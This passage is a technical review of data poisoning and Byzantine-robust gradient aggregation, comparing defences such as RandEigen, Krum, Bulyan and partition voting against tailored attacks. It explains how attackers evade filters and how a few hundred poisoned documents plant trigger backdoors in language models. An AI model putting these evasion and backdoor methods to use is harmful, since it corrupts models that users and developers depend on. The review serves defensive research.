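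These comparisons are with filters that construct a covariance matrix for each chunk. Power iteration can also run on the full gradients without constructing that matrix. Each step multiplies a vector by the n × p table of gradients and then by its transpose, which takes time proportional to np. RandEigen has the advantage of handling the full gradients only once, however many rounds of filtering follow, but the reported speed-ups do not measure this.

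The proven accuracy is much weaker than the speed. For ε up to 1/12, Lee and colleagues bound the expected error of their filter by

√20 × (2/ε + 2) × σ

This bound does not depend on p, but it rises from about 116σ at ε = 1/12 to about 900σ at ε = 1%. Less contamination should make the problem easier, so the increase probably comes from a loose proof rather than from the method. Still, the bound does not establish the error proportional to √ε that the original filter achieves.

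### What the clean gradients must look like

All these methods need the clean gradients to have limited variance in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary a great deal in a few directions and little in the rest. Suppose the clean variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in all others. A filter with a single threshold has to accept a variance of about 100 in every direction. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can then shift the mean by about 3.3 in a direction where the clean standard deviation is only 1.

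The filter also needs enough gradients to measure the variance reliably. With n clean gradients whose entries are independent and have variance 1, the largest variance in the sample is typically about

(1 + √(p/n))²

For 10,000 parameters, this is 1.21 with a million gradients but 121 with 100. A server with 100 honest workers would measure a variance of 121 in some direction even without an attack, and a filter with a threshold close to the true variance of 1 would keep discarding honest workers. The figure is lower if the gradients vary mainly in a few directions, but then a single threshold has the weakness just described.

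Finally, the trainer needs an upper limit on ε. RandEigen uses this limit in its stopping rules, Su and Xu assume that the server knows it, and Diakonikolas and colleagues based the number of examples to remove on the true amount of poison. If the limit is too low, the filter may stop while harmful outliers remain. If it is too high, a filter that removes a fixed share will discard clean gradients. Removing 10% of them can shift the mean by up to a third of a standard deviation, even without any poisoning.

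## Attacks fitted to the aggregation rule, and the limits no rule can pass

A server that sees only the reported gradients cannot reject a bad gradient that an honest worker might also have sent. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can therefore send vectors just inside the range the rule accepts.

The error this causes in a single step is small, but it points the same way every time, whereas the random errors of honest workers largely cancel. Over 10,000 independent steps, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per step adds up to about 100, while a bias of 0.1 per step adds up to 1,000. On a curved loss, the drift stops at the error floor described earlier, where the clean gradient is large enough to cancel the bias.

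### Shifts that hide in the noise

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) worked out how far attackers can shift the gradients they report before a median or trimmed mean stops moving with them. Bouaziz and colleagues imitated this attack, called Little Is Enough, with images.

Suppose 26 honest workers and 24 attackers report a gradient for one parameter, and the honest reports are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The median of 50 numbers is the average of the 25th and 26th in order. If two honest workers report less than the attackers, the attackers fill places 3 to 26 and the median equals their value. About two of 26 honest reports lie more than 1.43 standard deviations below the mean, so the attackers all report 1 − 1.43 = −0.43. The median and a trimmed mean that drops 24 values from each end are then both −0.43, and either one moves the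 parameter in the wrong direction. The ordinary mean is 0.31, which still has the right sign.

For the same numbers of workers, Baruch and colleagues give a shift of 1.75 instead of 1.43, because their formula divides the two workers by all 50 rather than by the 26 honest ones. In their experiments they used shifts of 1 or 1.5 to leave a margin. The attackers do not need to see the honest reports, since they can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own clean data.

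Krum can also select the same vector. Suppose each of p entries has independent noise of variance 1. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2p. If a vector shifts every entry of the mean by 1, its squared distance from each honest gradient is also about 2p, half from the shift and half from the noise. But the attackers all send the same vector, so the distances between their gradients are zero and their Krum scores are lower than those of the honest gradients.

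Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about 20% of them attackers, and a shift of one standard deviation. The workers sent updated parameters instead of gradients. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack removed 28% of that accuracy under ordinary averaging, 45% under a trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. Averaging did best because the honest workers diluted the shift to a fifth of its size. A server still cannot rely on averaging, because a single attacker could send an enormous vector instead.

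Much smaller shifts were enough to plant a backdoor. With 24% attackers and the shift set to 0.2 standard deviations, the MNIST model misclassified nearly every image with a bright square in one corner under both Krum and the trimmed mean. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

This attack depends on noise in the honest workers' reports, so reducing that noise weakens it. Worker momentum with γ = 0.9 cuts the honest standard deviation to about 0.23, so the attackers in the first example could shift their reports by only 0.33, and the median would stay positive at 0.67. As before, momentum helps less when the workers' data really differ.

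### Reversing the step

An aggregate can be close to the honest mean and still produce a step that increases the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that a robust rule should keep the inner product of the aggregate and the clean gradient nonnegative. Near a minimum, the clean gradient is small but the noise remains, so a small error in the aggregate is enough to reverse the step.

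They give two one-dimensional examples. In the first, three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers report −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. In the second, six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three attackers all report −0.1. Krum scores each value using its four nearest neighbours. Each attacker's score is 0.0244 and the lowest honest score, for the value 0, is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1.

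*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes this attack and Little Is Enough in the same form, in which all attackers send the honest mean plus a multiple of some vector. For Little Is Enough, the vector contains the standard deviation of each entry. For the reversal, it is the honest mean with its sign changed, so with a multiple of 1.1 the attackers send −0.1 times the honest mean.

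Reversed vectors work best against the median when they are long, so that they lie beyond every honest value on the wrong side, and against Krum when they are short, so that they stay near the honest cluster. In Xie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 11 attackers defeated Krum with reversed vectors no longer than the honest mean, but Krum withstood vectors ten times as long. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum only against very long reversed vectors, so their experiments missed the weakness. Plain averaging would have handled the short vectors well. If 11 of 25 workers send −0.1 times the honest mean, the average still points in the right direction and is about half as long as the honest mean.

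The attackers in these tests made up 44% to 48% of the workers, close to the most that any rule can tolerate. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not contradict the earlier proofs, which guarantee progress only while the clean gradient is longer than the error of the estimate. With 13 honest workers, 12 attackers and normal noise, the attackers can all report very low values, so that the median is the smallest honest value. On average, that value lies 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the attackers can reverse the expected step once the clean gradient is shorter than 1.67 standard deviations. Momentum with γ = 0.9 lowers this limit to about 0.38, and larger batches have a similar effect.

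### A large change in one coordinate

Two gradients can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every entry or by a large amount in one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this.

In a model with a million parameters and independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each entry of the gradient, two honest gradients are about 1,414 apart. If the attackers send the honest mean with 1,000 added to a single entry, their vector is also about 1,414 from each honest gradient, yet honest values of that entry hardly ever differ from their mean by more than 5. The largest change that keeps the attackers' vector within the usual distance between honest gradients grows like √p, where p is the number of parameters.

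El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Krum and the medoid, which is the reported gradient with the smallest total distance to the others. On MNIST, 27 of 57 workers attacked for only the first 50 epochs, and neither rule had produced a good model 950 epochs later. In another test, with 9 attackers among 39 workers, cutting the step size to a fifth let both rules withstand the attack but made training much slower.

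A rule that treats each coordinate separately does not have this weakness, because it compares the value of 1,000 only with honest values of the same entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches in a rule called Bulyan:

1. Apply Krum repeatedly, each time moving the gradient it picks into a separate set, until the set contains n − 2f gradients.
2. For each coordinate, find the median of the set and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

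Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f attackers. With 39 workers and 9 attackers, the first step keeps 21 gradients and the second averages only three values per coordinate. In tests with these numbers, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest gradients on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Like Krum, it takes time proportional to n²p.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each entry of Bulyan's result differs from an honest worker's entry by an amount proportional to σ/√p on average, where σ² is the total variance of an honest gradient. That is roughly the ordinary spread of a single entry. The bound rules out a huge change in one coordinate but permits an ordinary-sized change in all of them, which can add up to a total error of σ. Little Is Enough makes such changes. In the CIFAR-10 test by Baruch and colleagues, Bulyan lost 52% of its accuracy, more than the trimmed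 mean did. Bulyan's first step can also make matters worse by discarding honest gradients. If 12 of 51 workers are attackers, they may make up 12 of the 27 that remain.

The covariance filters described earlier can detect this kind of shift. If 20% of the gradients shift each of a million entries by one standard deviation, they add about 160,000 to the variance along the direction of the shift. With 40 honest workers and independent noise, sampling alone produces a variance of about 25,000 in any direction. The attack is therefore visible even with few workers, as long as the filter examines all the coordinates together.

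### Why filtering in blocks loses the guarantee

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents HIDRA, an attack on the filters that process each gradient in blocks of about 1,000 entries.

Within one block, the attackers all send the same vector, placed so that the largest variance just reaches the filter's threshold and the filter removes nothing. Suppose the clean variance is 1 in every direction, 20% of the gradients are bad, and the threshold is about 4.5 times the clean variance, as in existing implementations. The attackers can then place their vector 4.8 standard deviations from the clean mean, which shifts the average by 0.96. This shift is the error of order √ε that the theory allows. The attackers direct it against the honest mean gradient, so that the aggregate shrinks towards zero and the model learns little.

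A filter that examined the whole gradient would limit the total shift to 0.96 for a model of any size. In a model with a million parameters and 1,000 blocks, the attackers can cause that shift in every block. Shifts in different blocks are perpendicular, so they add up to 0.96 × √1,000, or about 30. With a billion parameters, the total would be about 960. The error grows like √(εp), as it does for the simple coordinate-wise rules.

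With 20% contamination, several models that Choudhary and colleagues trained fell from above 80% accuracy to below 10% under attacks fitted to the filter. Earlier attacks lowered these models' accuracy by less than five points. The attackers knew the filter and its threshold, but in some tests they had to estimate the honest mean from their own data.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that blocks are hard to avoid. They estimate that finding the direction of largest variance takes 150 seconds for 10,000 entries on one processor core, and that the time grows as p³. At that rate, a million entries would take almost five years per step. They also prove that, for certain inputs, any aggregation rule whose error doesn't depend on p could approximately find this direction with little extra work.

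However, HIDRA itself gives the running time of approximate methods as proportional to n²p, where n is the number of gradients and p is the number of entries in each. For 100 gradients with a million entries, that is about 10¹⁰ operations instead of 10¹⁸. RandEigen, published two years later, also works without blocks. HIDRA is strong evidence against filtering in blocks, but it does not show that a practical filter has to use them.

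### Two worlds with the same reports

Once half the workers are bad, no rule can limit the error. Suppose five of ten workers report 0 and the other five report 10. Either group could be the honest one. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its rule returns the same answer, which must be at least 5 away from the honest mean in one of them. If the second group reports 1,000 instead, that error is at least 500. Choosing the answer at random does not help, because the probabilities would also be the same in both cases. The server would need information from outside the reports, such as a data set it trusts.

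When fewer than half the workers are bad, the differences between honest workers limit how accurately any rule can estimate the honest mean. Suppose six of ten workers report 0, two report 1 and two report −1, and the server knows that two are bad but not which. If the two that report −1 are bad, the honest mean is 2/8 = 0.25. If the two that report 1 are bad, it is −0.25. The safest answer is 0, which is off by 0.25 in both cases, because any other answer is further off in one of them.

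In general, with f bad workers among n, the error can be at least

f/(n − f) × (largest distance between two honest gradients)

The factor is 0.11 with one bad worker in ten and 0.67 with four, and it approaches 1 as f approaches half of n. A similar argument gave the earlier lower bound on the robustness coefficient. More data per worker would reduce random noise but would not help here, because 1 and −1 are the workers' true gradients.

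Both arguments also hold for data poisoning. In the model that estimates a mean, a worker whose data points all equal a reports the gradient θ − a. If six workers hold data equal to 0, two hold 1 and two hold −1, all ten can follow the protocol, and nothing in the gradients shows which pair made up its data. So in one of the two cases, training ends at least 0.25 from the honest solution. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the limit of one half also applies to training on a single machine. If at least half the examples do not come from the intended distribution, no defence works, even for a convex loss with few parameters.

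For other convex models, the equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues also extends impossibility results for gradient attacks to poisoning. It shows that, under its conditions, every gradient attack that settles to a limit can be imitated by some data set. They conclude that every robust learning algorithm becomes more vulnerable as honest users' data differ more. In content moderation, for example, honest users disagree about which words are abusive, and a rule that discards outliers may discard the views of a minority.

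### More parameters, less agreement

Unpoisoned examples can have gradients that point in different directions, even when the same model generated all their labels. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows how an attacker can exploit this when the trainer applies the geometric median or a clipped mean to the per-example gradients of a linear or logistic regression.

Every non-zero gradient pulls the geometric median with strength 1. If all the poisoned gradients are zero, the median is therefore zero as long as the combined pull of the honest gradients is no greater than the number of poisoned points. In linear regression, the attacker draws inputs that look ordinary and labels each one exactly as the target model w would, which makes the poisoned gradients zero at w.

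The honest examples pull only weakly towards the clean solution θ* because each pull lies along its own input, and in high dimensions a random input is almost perpendicular to the line from w to θ*. With normally distributed inputs, an average of only about 0.8/√p of each pull acts along that line, and the rest mostly cancels across examples. With p = 10,000 parameters, a million honest examples pull towards θ* with a total strength of about 8,000, so about 8,000 poisoned points, less than 1% of the data, can hold training at w.

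Hoang's theorem assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, and requires

p ≥ 169/r²

where r is the ratio of poisoned to honest points. It also requires at least 1,024 parameters and at least 6,272 × p × ln p honest points. For any target, with probability at least 1 − 2/p, there is then a set of poisoned points that makes the aggregated gradient zero at that target. For r = 1%, the condition gives 1.69 million parameters, and Hoang concludes that linear models of that size are highly insecure if they train on web data. But the theorem also needs about 150 billion honest points in that case. The calculation above suggests that the true requirements are much lower.

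A zero gradient at w means that training would stay at w once there, but doesn't show that training would reach it. If the honest labels contain no noise, training would also stay at the clean solution θ*, because most of the gradients are zero there. Far from both points, the combined gradient of the honest examples is about 1/r times as large as that of the poison, so ordinary training would move towards θ*. Hoang therefore overstates the theorem by describing it as proof of arbitrary model manipulation.

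Hoang's experiments are closer to an actual attack, although they use the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which the theorem does not cover. One experiment trained a linear regression on 5,000 honest examples with up to 5,000 inputs, adding the most informative inputs first. Under attack, the error fell at first as the model grew, then rose above that of a model that always predicts zero. With the trimmed mean, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 did serious harm. The best number of inputs fell as the amount of poison rose. Linear classifiers on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images showed the same pattern with about one poisoned gradient per batch of 1,000.

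In these runs the attacker sent gradients directly and chose new ones at every step. In linear regression an attacker could produce the same gradients with data, but only by supplying new examples throughout training. The models also had far more parameters per example than the theorem allows. The experiments support Hoang's advice to use fewer parameters when training under attack, but they do not test the threshold. Hoang extends the argument to neural networks only informally.

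### When the ordinary mean does better

Hoang's poison against the geometric median consists of ordinary inputs with wrong labels. The same 8,000 points would do little harm if training used the mean instead. When the inputs vary equally in every direction, the least-squares solution is a weighted average of θ* and w, so training would move only 0.8% of the way from θ* to w.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study this advantage of the mean in distributed training. They consider bad workers who hold some wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol, such as users of an email system who mark spam as legitimate. The mean of all the reports is

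honest mean + ε × (mean of the bad gradients − honest mean)

If no bad gradient differs from the honest mean by more than A, the mean's error is at most εA. Peng and colleagues prove that A is finite for softmax regression, the many-class form of logistic regression, because a wrong label can change the error in each predicted probability by at most 1 and the worker cannot change the input that multiplies that error. When workers hold very different data, A is of the same order as the differences between honest gradients, so the mean's error matches the unavoidable error from the two-worlds argument up to a constant factor.

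Robust rules can do worse than the ordinary mean because they also discard or underweight honest gradients. Suppose six honest workers report 0 and three report 3, so the honest mean is 1. If one bad worker reports −1, the ordinary mean of the ten reports is 0.8, the trimmed mean with b = 1 is 0.75, and the median is 0. If the bad worker reported −91 instead, the ordinary mean would drop to −8.2, while the other two results would not change.

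The mean's advantage over the trimmed mean is small when few workers are bad and grows as more are. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the trimmed mean an error factor of order ε/(1 − 2ε). Leaving out constants, the trimmed mean's factor is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, and the mean's is 0.1. At ε = 0.4, the trimmed mean's factor is 2 and the mean's is 0.4.

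Their study concerns training without a server, where each participant combines its model with those of its neighbours in a network. A robust rule then depends on the share of bad models in each neighbourhood. Even if only one participant in ten is bad, someone with two neighbours may combine their own model with one good model and one bad one. A weighted mean can avoid this problem by using weights that give every participant the same total influence over the network.

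In one test, ten participants each held images of a single digit, and one of them relabelled every digit b as 9 − b. The weighted mean performed well on both networks Peng and colleagues tried, while five robust rules did much worse on one of them. They prove that the weighted mean can also do better when some honest participants are connected to others only through bad ones. A participant with wrong labels still passes on what it has learned from others, so a rule that rejects its model may cut off two honest groups from each other.

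Whether the mean or a robust rule is better depends on how large the bad gradients can be relative to the differences between honest ones. In linear regression, as earlier examples showed, an attacker who can change only labels can still produce a huge gradient with an extreme output. In classification, the gradients are limited if the attacker cannot change the inputs, but the mean is better only if the honest data also differ. In Yin and colleagues' test with altered labels, the images were split at random, so the honest gradients were much alike, and the median did much better than the mean.

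## How the defences perform when neural networks are trained on poisoned data

A single learner can use the aggregation rules designed for workers by treating each example in a batch as a worker. Bouaziz and colleagues did this when they tested MultiKrum against poisoned images.

### One learner and small batches

Applying these rules to single examples takes a lot of memory and computation, because ordinary training never produces a separate gradient for each example. The processor adds up the contributions of all the examples in a batch as it computes them, and keeps only the total. Taking a median requires holding all the separate gradients in memory at once. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a model with a billion parameters takes up 4 GB, so a batch of 32 takes 128 GB. MultiKrum also has to compare the 496 pairs of gradients in that batch. Clipping needs less memory, because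 the trainer can clip one gradient, add it to a running total and discard it before computing the next.

Averaging small groups first also saves memory. With eight groups of four, the trainer stores 32 GB instead of 128 GB. But one poisoned example contaminates its whole group, so if 5% of the data is poisoned, about 19% of the groups are contaminated. In about 4% of batches, at least half of the eight groups are contaminated, and their median can fail. With 32 separate gradients, half of the examples in the batch would have to be poisoned, which would almost never happen.

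The trainer also has to choose ε, and knowing the share of poison in the whole data set isn't enough, because the number of poisoned examples varies from batch to batch. If 5% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 32 contains 1.6 poisoned examples on average, but about 21% of batches contain three or more, which is too many for a rule that tolerates two. On the 60,000 images of MNIST, that is about 400 batches in every pass through the data.

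Those batches can do a lot of damage. In the earlier regression with clean inputs of 1 and −1 and θ* = 2, suppose that 5% of the examples are x = 1, y = −298. With the ordinary mean, training settles around θ = −13. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest of 32 gradients removes all the poison from 79% of the batches, but the rest pull θ down to an average of about −1.4. Dropping six from each end brings θ back to about 1.98, because fewer than one batch in a thousand then contains more poison than the rule can remove. To withstand 5% contamination, the trainer therefore has to prepare for 19% and discard 12 of every 32 gradients. The poisoned fraction varies less in larger batches, so with 1,000 examples per batch, preparing for about 7% gives similar protection.

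### Sever against gradient cancelling

Sever avoids the batch problem by filtering the whole data set after training. In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested it against gradient cancelling, their method for building poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at a harmful target. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost on MNIST. In the last two columns, the poison's pixel values stay within the range of the clean data.

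| Model | r | No defence | Sever | Range limit | Range limit and Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 0.1 | 63.8 | 59.8 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Three-layer network | 0.03 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Three-layer network | 0.1 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Convolutional network | 0.03 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Convolutional network | 0.1 | 20.1 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 11.3 |

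At r = 0.03, Sever recovered between 42% and 47% of the lost accuracy. At r = 0.1, it recovered only 6% for logistic regression and about a fifth for the two networks. This is probably because of the balance condition, which requires the average poisoned gradient to be about 33 times as long as the clean mean gradient when r = 0.03 but only 10 times as long when r = 0.1. An attacker with more poison can therefore make each example less conspicuous.

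Lu and colleagues present the range limit as a choice for the attacker, who accepts doing less damage to make the poison harder to filter. On these figures it is a poor choice, since the unrestricted poison did more harm even after Sever had removed what it could. As a defence, the limit has almost no downside, and at r = 0.1 it preserved far more accuracy than Sever did.

The test also favoured Sever. The filter removed as many examples as the attacker had added, a number a trainer would not normally know, and the attacker did not design the poison to evade the filter.

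### Voting instead of filtering

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that splits up the training data instead of changing the gradients. A hash function, which turns each example into a fixed but arbitrary number, assigns every example to one of k parts. The trainer fits a separate model to each part and combines the models' predictions by vote.

An inserted example lands in one part of the training data, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose 1,200 models vote on an image of a digit, and 700 choose 7 while 400 choose 1. Each changed vote narrows the lead of 300 by at most two, so an attacker who inserts fewer than 150 examples cannot change the result, whatever those examples contain. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an insertion, so it may change two votes. The guarantee holds only if each model's training is deterministic,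 because otherwise a vote could change by chance. It doesn't require a convex loss or any assumption about gradients.

The guarantee also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this requires a trigger that does not already cause errors in models trained without poisoned data. The vote on an image with the trigger then stays correct as long as its margin is wide enough.

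On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images, or about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against nine inserted images. Harder tasks need more examples per model, which leaves fewer models to vote. If a model needs n clean examples to classify an image correctly and the data set contains N, the vote can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A later version of the method, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), obtains stronger guarantees by placing each example in several overlapping subsets.

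Splitting the data reduces accuracy even without an attack. In Lu and colleagues' test on MNIST with 1,200 models, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.3% for logistic regression and from 99.1% to 95.5% for the convolutional network. They then added gradient-cancelling poison at r = 0.008. Compared with a single model trained on the poisoned data, voting raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.7% for logistic regression but lowered it from 96.4% to 93.9% for the convolutional network. A trainer who uses voting on such a network accepts lower accuracy under this attack in exchange for a guarantee against every possible attack, including much worse ones.

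### Clipping and noise from private training

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) borrowed a defence from privacy research. Differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise, so no single example has much influence on the model. Hong and colleagues had found that poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones and to point in different directions. They expected clipping to reduce the difference in length and noise to reduce the difference in direction. They chose their settings for accuracy rather than for meaningful privacy.

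The first experiment used a linear model trained to tell dresses from coats in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. With 40 randomly mislabelled images for every 100 clean ones, the model lost 2.8% of its accuracy in ordinary training and 1.1% with clipping at C = 4. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack by Jacob Steinhardt and co-authors. The model lost 17.8% of its accuracy without the defence and 21.7% with C = 2, and adding noise made no useful difference. Of the 4,320 poisoned images in that attack, 3,970 were copies of a single coat. Removing duplicates would have caught most of them, but clipping limits only the length of each copy's gradient, and thousands of short gradients in the same direction still add up to a large one.

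The defence worked better against targeted attacks that used one poisoned image or record to make the model misclassify one chosen test example. On a set of shopping records, clipping at C = 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 50% to 21%, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy. Adding noise reduced that loss to 15% and protected the model about as well.

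Attackers who could add several poisoned records overcame the clipping. At every setting of C, they succeeded against at least 94% of their targets in the shopping data, although the average number of records they needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. In a batch of 100, clipping limits each gradient's effect on the mean to C/100, so five poisoned gradients can together move it by up to C/20. Adding enough noise to bring the success rate down to 7% also reduced the model's accuracy by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues explain that the noise stays constant while the clean gradients shrink as the model learns, so the noise outweighs them late in training.

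### RandEigen's tests

Lee and colleagues tested the RandEigen filter in federated learning with attackers making up 20% of the participants, a larger share than most of these defences face. The image classifiers had about 262,000 parameters and trained for 100 steps with 100 participants. For the language test, 20 participants fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model with about 134 million parameters, for 20 steps to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the final accuracy under attacks that aimed to ruin the model. HIDRA is the attack designed for filters that work in blocks.

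| Data | Attack | RandEigen | Filter in blocks | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | Trimmed-mean attack | 94.1% | 94.1% | 14.7% |
| MNIST | HIDRA | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed-mean attack | 77.8% | 78.0% | 12.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HIDRA | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Film reviews | None | 92.5% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
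| Film reviews | HIDRA | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

RandEigen also held the success rates of two backdoor attacks on the image classifiers to between 3% and 14%, compared with 20% to 35% under plain averaging. It cut the success rate of a backdoor in BERT from 100% to 6.6%. RandEigen kept working up to a poisoned share of about a third. Beyond that, either the model's accuracy dropped sharply or the backdoors worked as well as they had without the defence.

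Two further tests on MNIST trained a single learner on poisoned data. One attack matched the gradient of a chosen misclassification, and the other targeted a subgroup of the data. With less than 5% of the data poisoned and no defence, the attacks succeeded 87% and 93% of the time. RandEigen reduced these rates to 4.2% and 3.1%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The poisoned gradients were clear outliers, which RandEigen filters best.

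RandEigen's developers produced these results using attacks that were not tailored to RandEigen. Lee and colleagues note that their version of HIDRA exploits a fixed threshold, which RandEigen doesn't have. A fairer comparison would use an attack fitted to RandEigen's stopping rule. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack might achieve its goal without biasing any single step by much, and no filter of this kind would stop it.

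The running times for BERT are puzzling, too. RandEigen took about 1.6 seconds per step, less than the 2.5 seconds it needed for the small image classifier. BERT has about 500 times as many parameters and the test had a fifth as many participants, so if running time were proportional to np, it should have risen roughly a hundredfold. Perhaps the filter processed only some of BERT's parameters. If so, the test is weaker evidence that the method works on large models.

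### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Some researchers doubt that poisoned data can do much harm in practice. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute this view to Virat Shejwalkar and co-authors, who evaluated attacks on production federated learning in 2022. Bouaziz and colleagues reply that targeted attacks with correctly labelled images have been effective and hard to notice. Both views can be right, because ruining a network's overall accuracy usually takes much more poisoned data than making it learn one specific behaviour.

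Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned data it takes to put a backdoor in a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of clean text per parameter, a standard amount, so larger models received proportionally more. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack counted as successful if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

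The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 while the effect stayed about the same.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to add a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into each batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate steps. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

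The study does not establish whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviours learned during initial training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

#### Why a small gradient error is not enough

With 0.00016% of the data poisoned, an error bound of σ√ε allows the mean gradient to be off by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation. A small linear model shows why this does not rule out a backdoor. One of its inputs is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the weight v on that input starts at 0. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so their gradient for v is always zero. A poisoned example that contains only the trigger, with a target output of 1, has the gradient −(1 − v). With one example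 per step and a step size of 0.02, each poisoned example closes 2% of the remaining gap between v and 1. After 50 poisoned examples v is 0.64, and after 250 it is 0.99, regardless of how many clean examples come in between.

The error floor of robust gradient descent offers no protection here, because the clean risk has no curvature in the direction of v. The weaker guarantee, that training reaches a point where the clean gradient is small, holds equally at v = 0.99 and v = 0. Real language models are less extreme, since clean training did weaken the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But clean text contains few or no examples of the trigger, so it can only weakly counteract what the model learns from the poison.

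A robust rule may still block such a backdoor. In the linear example, the median of the per-example gradients keeps v at zero as long as most examples in each batch lack the trigger. But the median would also prevent the model from learning anything else that appears in only a few documents, such as the meaning of a rare word. A covariance filter interferes less with rare examples but may also miss the poison, because one gradient ten standard deviations from the mean in a batch of 1,000 raises the variance in that direction only from 1 to about 1.1.

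Voting guarantees a prediction against 250 inserted documents only if the winning answer leads by more than 500 votes. The trainer would therefore need at least 501 language models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text.

Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning of BERT is some evidence that robust aggregation can work on a language model. But BERT is less than a quarter of the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, and a fifth of the participants in Lee and colleagues' test were attackers, who all sent outlying gradients. A filter for the initial training of a large language model would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions, and most batches would contain none of them.
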